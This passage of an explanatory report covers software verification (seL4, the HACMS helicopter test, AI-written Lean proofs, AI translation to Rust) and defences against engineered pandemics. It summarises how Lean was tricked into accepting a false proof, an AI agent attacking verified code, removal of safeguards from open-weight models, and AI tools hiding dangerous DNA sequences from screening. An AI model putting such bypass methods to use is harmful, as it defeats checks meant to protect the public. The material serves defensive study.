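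Suppose a customer with £100 asks to withdraw −£50. Since −50 is less than 100, the program sets the balance to 100 − (−50) = £150. It has obeyed both rules and the proof is still valid, but the customer has gained £50 without depositing anything. The programmers can add a third rule, that the new balance never exceeds the old one. This conflicts with rule 2 for negative amounts, so they also have to limit the subtraction in rule 2 to amounts of zero or more and make the program refuse negative ones. But somebody has to think of the third rule first, and even then a thief with a stolen card could empty the account, because the specification does not cover who is making the withdrawal.

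The checker is small so that people can trust a proof without trusting its author, which matters when the author is an AI system. Lean, a programming language and proof-writing tool, has a small checking core of this kind. Lean (2026) lists independent versions that other programmers have written in different languages, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

Users lose this advantage if they choose to trust more software than the core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the firm got Lean to accept a few lines as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. Lean's logical definition of extracting a piece of text gave an empty result for an impossibly distant position, while the compiled code gave the whole text. This mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The checking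 core was sound. The trick needed an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and Lean shows that extra assumption to anyone who checks what a proof relies on. Its developers finished fixing the problem within five days.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one flaw in it can expose the whole machine. A microkernel contains only the essentials and leaves other jobs, such as controlling a camera, to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the C code of a microkernel always does what its specification requires. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

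The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The top level, the abstract specification, states what happens for each request a program can make. The middle level adds the data structures and algorithms, which the team first tried out in a prototype. The bottom level is the C code. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step at the middle level, and that every step there matches one in the abstract specification. The proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are hostile, so the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

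Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. One example is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right kind. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Before they began the last stage of the proof, students had been using the kernel and other programmers were adapting it for a different processor, which had exposed 16 flaws in the code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple slips such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack.

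Klein and colleagues acknowledged the proof's limits. It assumes that the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions) and the hardware work correctly, and it does not cover 600 lines of low-level assembly code or 1,200 lines that start the machine. They later extended the proof to the machine instructions for one type of processor, which removes the need to trust the compiler there. They accepted the cynic's objection that a verified program has exactly the same bugs as its specification, but wrote that seL4's specification is easier for people to check than the C code because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size when both are written in the same notation.

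### The cost for a larger kernel

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per person-year. Nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues thought a second, similar kernel would take only six. The table applies these rates to a kernel of 40 million lines, roughly the size of Linux.

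| Work counted | Person-years for 8,700 lines | Lines per person-year | Person-years for 40 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the proof work | 20 | 435 | 92,000 |
| Only the work specific to seL4 | 11 | 790 | 51,000 |
| The team's estimate for a second kernel | 6 | 1,450 | 28,000 |

All of these are probably too low, because the work would grow faster than the code. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant, so a kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants needs four times as many checks. Changes can take a lot of work for the same reason. One change affected less than 5% of seL4's code but took about a person-year to re-verify, while adding a small, self-contained feature took less than a week. Linux developers constantly make both kinds of change.

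Proving every part of a large system correct with human labour alone would cost more than anyone could pay. A cheaper approach is to prove only the small part that keeps the other parts separate from one another.

### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA tried that approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013 its red team, professional hackers hired to attack its own systems, broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

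*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer. It had run a single large program on Linux, so an intruder who got in anywhere could reach everything. The engineers first moved that program, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4, then divided it among several virtual machines that could exchange only the messages the design allowed. Next they rewrote the parts that handle encryption and ground commands, using a language that rules out many common errors. They left the camera on ordinary Linux and expected it to have flaws.

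According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera's virtual machine, as though an attack on it had already succeeded. The team could send false camera data to the rest of the system, which checked the data before using it, but could not get out of the virtual machine. The result was the same in flight in 2017, with test pilots on board.

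The test was demanding because the attackers could read all the code and documentation and started with access to part of the system. But the analysis of a small drone with the same design assumed that nobody could break the encryption, and it left out radio jamming. DARPA wrote that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's part of the system. The engineers were more cautious. They had proofs for the kernel and for much of how the parts fit together, but their argument that the whole aircraft was secure was still informal. DARPA (2025) also reported that nobody had hacked the system since. This would be stronger evidence if many people had been able to try, although attackers at a public hacking conference did fail to hack DARPA's drone.

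The approach also works for unmodified software. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing software for coordinating several drones inside a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission. But isolation does not help if the permitted messages are dangerous. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the protocols that carry commands from ground stations to drones do not account for deliberate misuse.

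### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence on how proofs fail in practice is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for flaws in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers, and found 16.

None of the 16 flaws was in the proved protocols, which are known to be hard to get right, while similar systems without proofs had many flaws there. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and the other three were in the verification tools, some of which could be made to accept an incorrect program. In one system, the proved code assumed that the network never loses or duplicates messages. Real networks do both, so users could receive out-of-date answers.

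The connecting layers were only a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing tool aimed at those layers, and it detected 13 of the 16 flaws. So a proof can shrink the area that defenders have to search for flaws, though they still have to search. All three systems were research prototypes, and commercial ones might have better connecting code.

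CompCert, a commercially available verified C compiler, shows the same pattern. A 2011 study of compilers found flaws in the unverified part of CompCert but none in the verified part that optimises the code, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

Hardware can also let information leak from software that meets its specification. The seL4 team proved that, on a suitably configured system, one program cannot read another's data without permission. That proof does not cover timing, because the specification leaves out how long operations take. Two programs on one processor share parts of its memory system, so one may be able to infer something about the other's secrets by timing its own operations.

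Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, warns of the simpler mistake of proving a design and then writing the program by hand. The proof covers only the design, so it doesn't rule out errors that the programmers or their AI tools make in the code.

### Proofs written by AI

If AI systems can write proofs, they could replace much of the 92,000 person-years of work with computing time. The clearest example so far is zlib, which a great deal of software uses to compress data. By April 2026, ten AI agents had written a version of it in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing any compressed file under a gigabyte returns the original exactly. In June, Lean presented a version in which the user sets the size limit.

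This theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, because the output would always match the original. It also does not cover files from elsewhere, such as one an attacker made. Other theorems in the project cover parts of the compression format itself, and somebody has to judge whether the theorems together cover what users need.

The blogger at kirancodes.me tested the result by removing the theorems and documentation and asking an AI agent to attack the program. The agent, which was not told that the code had proofs, ran it on more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two flaws outside it. The part that reads archive files had no theorems, and a tiny file labelled as enormous could crash it. The other flaw was in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume to be correct, and it affected every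 version of Lean at the time.

AI can also produce very long proofs. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines in a different proof language, or about 23 for each line of C. At that ratio, 13 million lines would cover a program of about 565,000 lines, and a 40-million-line kernel would need about 70 proofs the size of the Fermat one. This comparison indicates only the scale of the task, because mathematics and operating systems are very different.

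Specifications would then be a larger share of the human work. The seL4 specification has about 4,900 lines. At the same ratio, a kernel of 40 million lines would need about 22 million lines of specification, and reviewing them at ten lines an hour would take about 1,250 person-years. That is a small fraction of the 92,000 person-years, but the reviewers would need to understand both the mathematics and what users want. AI systems could write the specifications too, but a mistake in one might then go unnoticed, as the negative withdrawal did.

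Some projects avoid part of this by proving less. In August 2026, the company Runtime Verification rewrote a piece of the Linux kernel in Rust and proved in Lean that no input can cause undefined behaviour, the kind of error that attackers often exploit. The proof allows the code to stop in a controlled way or run forever, so an attacker might still be able to hang it.

These are individual successes on selected programs. They do not show how often AI would succeed on a typical program, which may be badly documented or have no clear statement of what it is supposed to do.

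### Rewriting code by the million lines

Another option is to remove one large class of flaws automatically. Programs in C and C++ can read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers use such errors to take control. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that memory errors account for about 70% of security flaws in C and C++ programs. In Google's Android, they fell from 76% to 24% of security flaws in six years as the project moved towards languages like Rust. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, the number of memory errors fell by 90%.

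IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030 for about $100 million, or $1 a line. The seL4 proof cost about $460 a line, if a verification specialist costs $200,000 a year. Translation into Rust gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof, because a Rust version of the bank function would still have accepted the negative withdrawal.

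IFP expects the translation to save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit one flaw in 200, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. Avoiding one memory flaw then saves about $27,000, so the estimate requires about 74,000 such flaws in the 100 million lines. There might be far fewer, but avoiding even a tenth as many would save twice the project's cost.

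However, a daily.dev summary of an IEEE Spectrum article on the project lists securing the $100 million among the main challenges, along with a shortage of Rust experts. The summary also reports that AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with supervision.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters from C to safe Rust. Interpreters are programs that run other programs, and they often handle untrusted input. These six had between 6,000 and 23,000 lines of code, and each needed only 1 to 11 brief interventions from a person. All six translations passed the interpreters' existing tests, although tests cannot show that a new program behaves like the old one on every input. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes a $5 million award to four universities under TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that funds related research.

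*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement whose writer wants to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. That is more than 6,000 lines per working hour, far more than anyone can read, and IFP already considers human review the main bottleneck in translation. At that speed, people would have to rely on automatic checks, and the safety of the new code would depend on how good those checks were. This is an argument for adding proofs during the translation.

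Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to make proofs easier to produce through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. If each specialist costs £150,000 a year, that would pay for about 390 person-years, enough to verify some 170,000 lines of code at seL4's rate. The programme therefore depends on AI doing most of the proof work.

ARIA also planned to build specialised AI for this, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). The programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled that part because he expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated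 wires.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems, moved its focus to cybersecurity and appointed Nora Ammann to direct the programme. In 2026 it invited teams to propose the most ambitious security-critical systems they could verify, and other teams to attack the results. ARIA expects to fund only a few of these projects. Kathleen Fisher, who led the helicopter programme at DARPA, now runs the agency. The plan has changed twice in about six months, which makes it hard to predict what the programme will deliver, though ARIA made both changes because AI was improving faster than it had expected.

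### Which attacks a proof stops

A proof protects verified code against malformed data better than any search for flaws. In the 100-flaw example, defenders who find 90% of the flaws still leave some for an attacker with a different method. A proof removes every flaw that the specification rules out, and it still holds if the attacker later gets a better AI model. Proofs are therefore especially valuable against the superintelligent attacker in *AI 2027*. That attacker would instead look for mistakes in what the proof assumes about the hardware, the connecting code and the specification, so defenders would need to put their remaining effort there.

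Proofs give much less protection against attacks that exploit people. In the attempted $1.5 million bank fraud, a verified email system would still have delivered the criminals' messages. A verified helicopter would obey a command from someone who had stolen the right cryptographic key. As memory errors become rarer, IFP expects attackers to turn to methods like deception and key theft.

Removing most flaws may also leave enough for an attacker. If 70% of serious flaws are memory errors and a translation into Rust removes all of them, a program with one serious flaw has a 70% chance of ending up with none, but a program with ten has only about a 3% chance. The gain is larger where attackers need to combine several flaws, as they usually do in Firefox, because removing one can break the attack.

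### How much code, and when

By late 2026, people and AI systems had proved components of thousands of lines and translated programs of tens of thousands. Both sizes are enough for important targets, including encryption, the code that reads untrusted files, and the small kernels that isolate other programs from each other. A full proof of something like Linux is far out of reach at the rate people write proofs, and nobody has shown that AI can do it. If IFP's project were funded and met its target, it would cover 100 million lines by 2030, about two and a half times the size of the kernel in the table.

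The new code then has to be installed. IFP acknowledges that operators of critical infrastructure often run outdated software because they fear disrupting a stable system. A hospital scanner whose manufacturer has closed will not have its software rewritten in Rust. Its owner could in principle put a small verified device between the scanner and the network, as ARIA's firewall would do for a power station. The device could block traffic that breaks its rules, but the flaws in the scanner's software would remain.

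Owners who do switch should have fewer updates to install. Klein and colleagues note that bug fixes, otherwise a common kind of change, no longer occur once a kernel has been proved correct. That would help hospital technicians who already receive more patches than they can test.

The devices in Buterin's 2042 story do not exist in large numbers yet, so their makers could build them on a verified kernel from the start, which is cheaper than replacing old software later. A filter's controller does a simple job, and engineers could write a short specification for it. An air tester is harder to protect. Engineers could isolate it, like the helicopter's camera, so that an intruder could reach nothing else, but the intruder could still make it report a virus that wasn't there or miss a real one.

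## Engineered pandemics: what AI gives attackers and defenders

Secure software could keep hackers out of an air filter or a virus tester, but those devices also have to stop a disease, and many specialists think biology currently favours the attacker. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, compared cybersecurity and biology in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He had some hope that defence could keep up with AI-led cyberattacks if people invested in it. Biology worried him more because an attack could kill millions of people and is harder to defend against.

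### Why attackers may have the advantage

Once released, a contagious germ spreads by itself, but defenders have to notice it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, much of the harm happens before that help arrives. Amodei calls this an asymmetry between attack and defence. He thinks better technology could shift the balance, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

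Yet biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term resilience, on the simplest reason: most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the training and resources to make a biological weapon. Amodei thinks people with the skill may be less likely to have the motive, since someone disciplined enough to finish a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in 1995, failed to make a biological weapon even though one of its members was a trained virologist.

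Amodei fears that AI will give the skill to engineer a pandemic to people who already have the motive. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill, and one in 100,000 of them would try in any year. On average, there would be one attempt a decade. If AI gave the skill to a million people who were no more inclined to try, there would be ten attempts a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why he worries about how many people have the skill, even if nearly all of them are harmless. He also expects a larger share of the newcomers to try.

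Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not want to use AI to start a pandemic. Attackers might infect themselves, would struggle to choose their victims, and would need months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He would bet against an attack as soon as many people are able to carry one out. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because a method that doesn't appeal to killers now could appeal to them later. Murderers often copy one another, and mass shootings became more common as serial killing declined, with no change in technology to explain it.

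### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work alone through five tasks modelled on the stages of making a virus, none of which used a dangerous one. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety filters off.

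Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, about twice the rate in the other group, the difference would still have been within the range of chance.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial ended. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. The AI group tended to get further before failing, and a larger share of it succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

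One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If practical skill is the main barrier, a better chatbot may not help much.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. RAND, a research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Practical skill was therefore not the only barrier, and newer models could remove the barrier of bad advice by making fewer mistakes. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security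 when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb.

Written tests also suggest that novices get less help from a model than it could give them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may not have known what to ask or when to believe the answer. The gap between novices using AI and models alone could shrink if AI systems learn to take the lead, in the way that Amodei imagines a technical-support worker guiding a customer through a repair.

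### Newer models and trained users

The trial's models were already old when the results appeared in February 2026. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the trial's interval and tripling is just outside it, although Anthropic measured different tasks. Anthropic responded by releasing its models from Claude Opus 4 onwards with stronger protections. Amodei thought that by early 2026, models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree but no biology training through the whole process.

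Anthropic went further in June 2026, writing in its system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is assessing its own products, and most of the underlying tests are private, so outsiders can't easily check these judgements.

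The independent evidence about newer models comes mainly from planning and question-answering. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July by a panel that advises on American policy, cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon with access to a leading model. Having a plan doesn't mean being able to make the weapon, as the novices in the laboratory found. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots had received detailed and alarming answers. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Other experts agreed that an attack would still require a lot of expertise.

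Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have some expertise. If AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4, the second view looks stronger, because people in the middle gain most. A novice with a 6.6% chance would gain less than 3 percentage points, a trained person with a 40% chance would gain 16, and an expert with a 90% chance could gain at most 10. Novices would add more successful attacks than trained people only if they made more than about six times as many attempts.

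Nobody knows whether the multiplier is the same for everyone. AI might help novices more, because they have more to learn, or less, because they can't recognise a wrong answer. But the calculation is a reason not to be too reassured by the trial, since a modest multiplier matters least for the group it tested.

At least one person in the field expects the evidence to arrive soon and in a worse form. In September, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, who anticipated a biological equivalent of the alarm over Mythos and possibly a serious incident within a year.

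### Delaying the attacker

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed a strategy for a world in which thousands of people could start a pandemic. He argued that governments should keep dangerous knowledge and materials away from attackers while building systems that detect outbreaks early and prevent nearly all infections.

Delay matters because techniques spread. Esvelt cites research finding that other laboratories typically reproduce an advance from a leading biology laboratory within about a year, undergraduates and other people with moderate skills within five years, and high-school students within 12 or 13. If AI lets high-school students do it within six years, defenders lose about half the time they expected to have.

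When Esvelt wrote, he knew of no virus that anyone had credibly shown could cause a new pandemic. He thought this ignorance was protective, which makes this a case of Nielsen's recipes for ruin. He wanted governments to stop paying scientists to look for such viruses, agree a treaty against the relevant experiments, and make laboratories insure themselves against catastrophe. He also wanted companies that make custom DNA to check every order, and estimated that universal checks could cut unauthorised access more than 100-fold.

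Progress on checking DNA orders has been slow. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that proper checks would have stopped. In January 2026 he noted that American suppliers were not federally required to check orders. The US government has since imposed new rules, which drew what Homeland Security Newswire calls "tempered praise" from specialists. According to the commission, researchers showed in late 2025 that AI design tools could disguise dangerous sequences from most commercial checking software. The checking software will need frequent updates, like the programs in the previous sections.

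AI companies also delay attackers by preventing their models from helping them. Anthropic runs a second AI system that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. For some models, this accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running them. Amodei worries that companies will compete by dropping such filters, and would like the law to remove that incentive. Even with such a law, anyone could still download open-weight models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove the safeguards from these models, and many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested. Amodei also supports compulsory checks on DNA orders as a complement to safeguards on AI.

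Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report of August 2026 that recommends nine measures of these kinds. RAND treats readiness for an outbreak as a deterrent, because an attack is less attractive if hospitals and health agencies would soon contain it. That could work on a government or on a group that wants to extract concessions. Esvelt thought it would not work on the people who concern him most, zealots who simply want mass death. He counted more than 1,000 of them, and more than 1,000 extremists who want to coerce others and might respond to deterrence.

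### What happens in 99 days

If delay fails, the outcome depends on how fast the disease spreads and how soon protection arrives. An outbreak that started with one case and doubled every three days would double 33 times in 99 days, reaching about 8.6 billion cases, slightly more than the number of people alive. A real outbreak would slow down before then, like the tripling one described earlier, but a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would still come after most of the damage.

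CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of scientists sequencing a new virus, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission. American and G7 plans have the same target. Esvelt compared this target with the spread of the omicron variant of Covid, which scientists in South Africa sequenced in November 2021. Within 100 days, omicron had infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of people in Europe.

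The target also leaves out the time an outbreak spreads unnoticed before anyone reads the genome. An attacker could start with many infections in several places. Starting with 1,000 cases instead of one skips about ten doublings, or 30 days if cases double every three days.

Slowing the spread has a much larger effect than one might expect from these numbers, because the reduction compounds with each round of infection. Suppose each round takes five days. For cases to double every three days, each case must infect about 3.2 others. The table shows what happens if barriers such as masks and cleaner air prevent part of that transmission from the first day.

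| Share of transmission prevented | People each case infects | Days for the outbreak to double | Cases after 99 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3 | 8.6 billion |
| 25% | 2.4 | 4 | 29 million |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.5 | 9,400 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 14.5 | 110 |

Barriers that prevent half of transmission don't stop this outbreak, because each case still infects more than one other person. But they slow it enough that hospitals could cope until a vaccine arrives. If the barriers went up only on day 60, after the outbreak had doubled 20 times, there would already be about a million cases. Vaccines would arrive too late to be the first line of defence against a disease this fast, and so would barriers bought after the outbreak began.

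### Masks and filtered air

Masks and filters reduce the number of germs a person breathes in. Esvelt considers a severe case in which someone with a disease as contagious as measles releases more than 100 infectious particles a minute in a small room, where they linger for more than 100 minutes. Another person in the room might be exposed to as many as 10,000 particles. A powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump pushes air through a high-grade filter into a mask, would cut that to between one and six. He stresses that such estimates are very imprecise.

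A tenfold cut in the dose can reduce infections by much less than tenfold. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − exp(−dose), where a dose of 1 is the amount that infects 63% of people. For someone who would have breathed in a dose of 0.5, a tenfold cut lowers the chance of infection from 39% to about 5%. For someone who would have breathed in a dose of 10, it lowers the chance from almost 100% to 63%. Barriers therefore reduce infections by the smallest proportion among the most heavily exposed people, such as nurses, who need the best equipment.

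Esvelt's first priority was to protect the workers who keep society running. He estimated that those who provide food, water, power, policing, health care and critical manufacturing make up about 10% of the American population, or some 34 million people today. They would need respirators that are comfortable enough to wear all day and can be taken off without touching a contaminated surface. He thought that no suitable design existed in 2022 but that one could be made without a scientific breakthrough. At $200 each, respirators for all these workers would cost about $7 billion, plus replacement filters.

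Equipping a tenth of the population is meant to keep food and electricity flowing while everyone else stays at home. It would not stop an epidemic. In the example above, it would lower the number of people each case infects from 3.2 to 2.9. Workers also have to trust the equipment enough to go to work during a deadly epidemic, and building that trust is harder than buying the equipment.

Companies may also be reluctant to hold stockpiles, because masks stored for an emergency earn nothing in normal years and the government might seize them when the emergency comes. Amodei mentions resilience markets as a possible solution. Under this scheme, the government would promise in advance to pay an agreed price for equipment in an emergency, so companies could store it at their own expense and expect a profit. The promise costs little until an emergency happens, but companies have to believe that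 a future government will keep it.

Cleaner air protects even people who take no precautions. Replacing a room's air with fresh or filtered air ten times as often reduces the concentration of airborne germs to about a tenth of its former level, other things being equal. Esvelt notes that aircraft, with more than 20 air changes an hour, were considerably safer from Covid than other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that standard is expensive and often noisy. It also does little to protect two people talking face to face, because germs pass between them before the ventilation can remove them.

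### Far-UVC light

Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps harm skin and eyes, so building owners have to point them at the ceiling. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, between 200 and 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely gets past the dead outer layer of skin or the tear film on the eye, but it can still penetrate something as small as a virus. People could therefore work beneath far-UVC lamps.

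According to Esvelt, each 1 to 2 millijoules of this light per square centimetre removes about 90% of germs in the air or on a surface. An American body that sets workplace guidelines allows skin to receive 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Over eight hours that is about 1 millijoule a minute, so lamps running at the limit would remove 90% of the germs every minute or two. An international body's limit was about twenty times lower, and lamps kept within it would take about twenty times as long.

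Killing germs as they pass from one person's mouth to another's in conversation is harder. Esvelt thought lamps would need to deliver about 1 millijoule every second, 60 times the rate that the American limit allows over a working day. He suggested lamps that switch on only when someone speaks, coughs or sneezes. An average person speaks for about 6,400 seconds a day, so even these lamps would deliver 13 times the limit if all the talking happened under them. His proposal therefore requires regulators to raise the limits, and he wanted large safety studies first.

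When Esvelt wrote, no one had shown how far the lamps reduce infection in real buildings. Laboratory results like the 90% figure are weak evidence of how many infections the lamps would prevent, because people may still catch a virus at home even if the lamps kill it in the air elsewhere. Esvelt described a trial that could measure the effect. An employer with many sites would install lamps at all of them, switch on a random half and test everyone for common infections for a year.

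Cost also limits the use of the lamps. Esvelt estimated that they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, which is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker in an office that gives each worker 10 square metres. He also estimated that common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker a year, so the office would break even only if the lamps prevented between half and all of that loss. A crowded waiting room with one person for every two square metres would pay only $200 to $400 per person. He hoped that LEDs would eventually replace the lamps, but they would first have to become at least 50 times more efficient.

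### Vaccines, antibodies and drugs

AI is best known in biology for helping to design molecules. Models can predict a protein's shape and propose new proteins. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects specialised models to speed up the search for treatments, and cites GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that OpenAI introduced in April 2026. In May OpenAI followed it with an effort called Rosalind Biodefense.

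Vaccine design, though, already takes little of the time needed to deploy a vaccine. Most of that time goes on testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that scientists could design an effective mRNA vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. If AI cut that to one hour, an outbreak that doubles every three days would be about 20% smaller when the vaccine arrived. Halving the whole 99-day wait would make the outbreak tens of thousands of times smaller, but about 100,000 people would still have caught the disease by day 50.

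AI could shorten some of those stages, for example by helping to plan trials or run factories, but a trial would still have to wait for participants' immune systems to respond and for enough participants to be exposed to the virus. Esvelt suggested preparing ring vaccination trials, in which doctors vaccinate the contacts of each known case, so that the trial itself slows the outbreak. He also wanted vaccine factories around the world, because a vaccine that one country makes in 100 days may reach others much later.

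Injected antibodies can protect people sooner after a dose than a vaccine can, because the body does not have to learn to make them. AI tools that design proteins could help find antibodies for a new virus. But each person needs an injection, the effect wears off within months, and factories would have to produce enough for millions of people. In the first weeks, antibodies would probably go to doctors, nurses and the families of known cases.

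Only medicines that exist before an outbreak could be ready on its first day. Bengio and colleagues list broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many related viruses, among the promising measures. Esvelt supported developing and stockpiling them but called them unreliable against an attacker, because a capable one could design a virus to resist any publicly known drug or vaccine. Even natural diseases can be hard to counter, and scientists still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work.

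### Whether barriers could reverse the advantage

That weakness of medicines is the main reason to expect more from barriers. A vaccine has to match the virus, and an attacker may know which vaccines exist. A filter removes particles of a given size whatever germ they carry, and ultraviolet light damages genetic material of every kind. Barriers that are already running also work before anyone has identified the disease. Esvelt argued that technologies "capable of effectively immunising nations" were within reach at a small fraction of current defence budgets. If he is right, barriers would take away the attacker's main advantage in biology, which is that a released germ multiplies by itself.

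Biology could still look offence-dominant if judged by the cost of defence relative to attack. At Esvelt's prices, lamps for a billion square metres of shared indoor space would cost $100 billion to $200 billion a year, and an attack would cost far less. But if the lamps prevented enough colds and influenza to pay for themselves, defence would have no net cost, however cheap the attack. The ratio therefore depends on the price of a lamp and on how many sick days it prevents. A workplace trial could measure the sick days without waiting for a pandemic.

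Esvelt did not expect lamps alone to contain a disease as contagious as measles, so he combined them with respirators and early warning. People will put up with respirators and isolation when a disease is obviously deadly, but few will take precautions against one that spreads quietly and seems mild. In that case, protection has to come from the building itself.

He also proposed a phone system that would tell people how close the infection had come in their network of contacts. In his illustration, a person has 27 direct contacts, 837 people two steps away and more than 776,000 four steps away. The first warning would come when somebody four steps away tested positive, early enough to put on a mask or cancel a party. Phones would exchange the records in encrypted form. The system works only if enough people use it, but not every infected person would have to take part, because users could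 report that a contact was infected without saying which one.

The main objection is that barriers in shared buildings don't protect people at home. Under the formula used earlier for Buterin's 18-fold cut, a disease with an R0 of 10 could keep growing even if only a fifth of its transmission took place where there were no barriers. But that formula overstates the danger from homes, because a household has only a few people to infect. If shared buildings were completely safe, an infection that entered a home would die out there unless somebody carried it to another home. The outbreak's growth would then depend on family visits, parties and shared cars.

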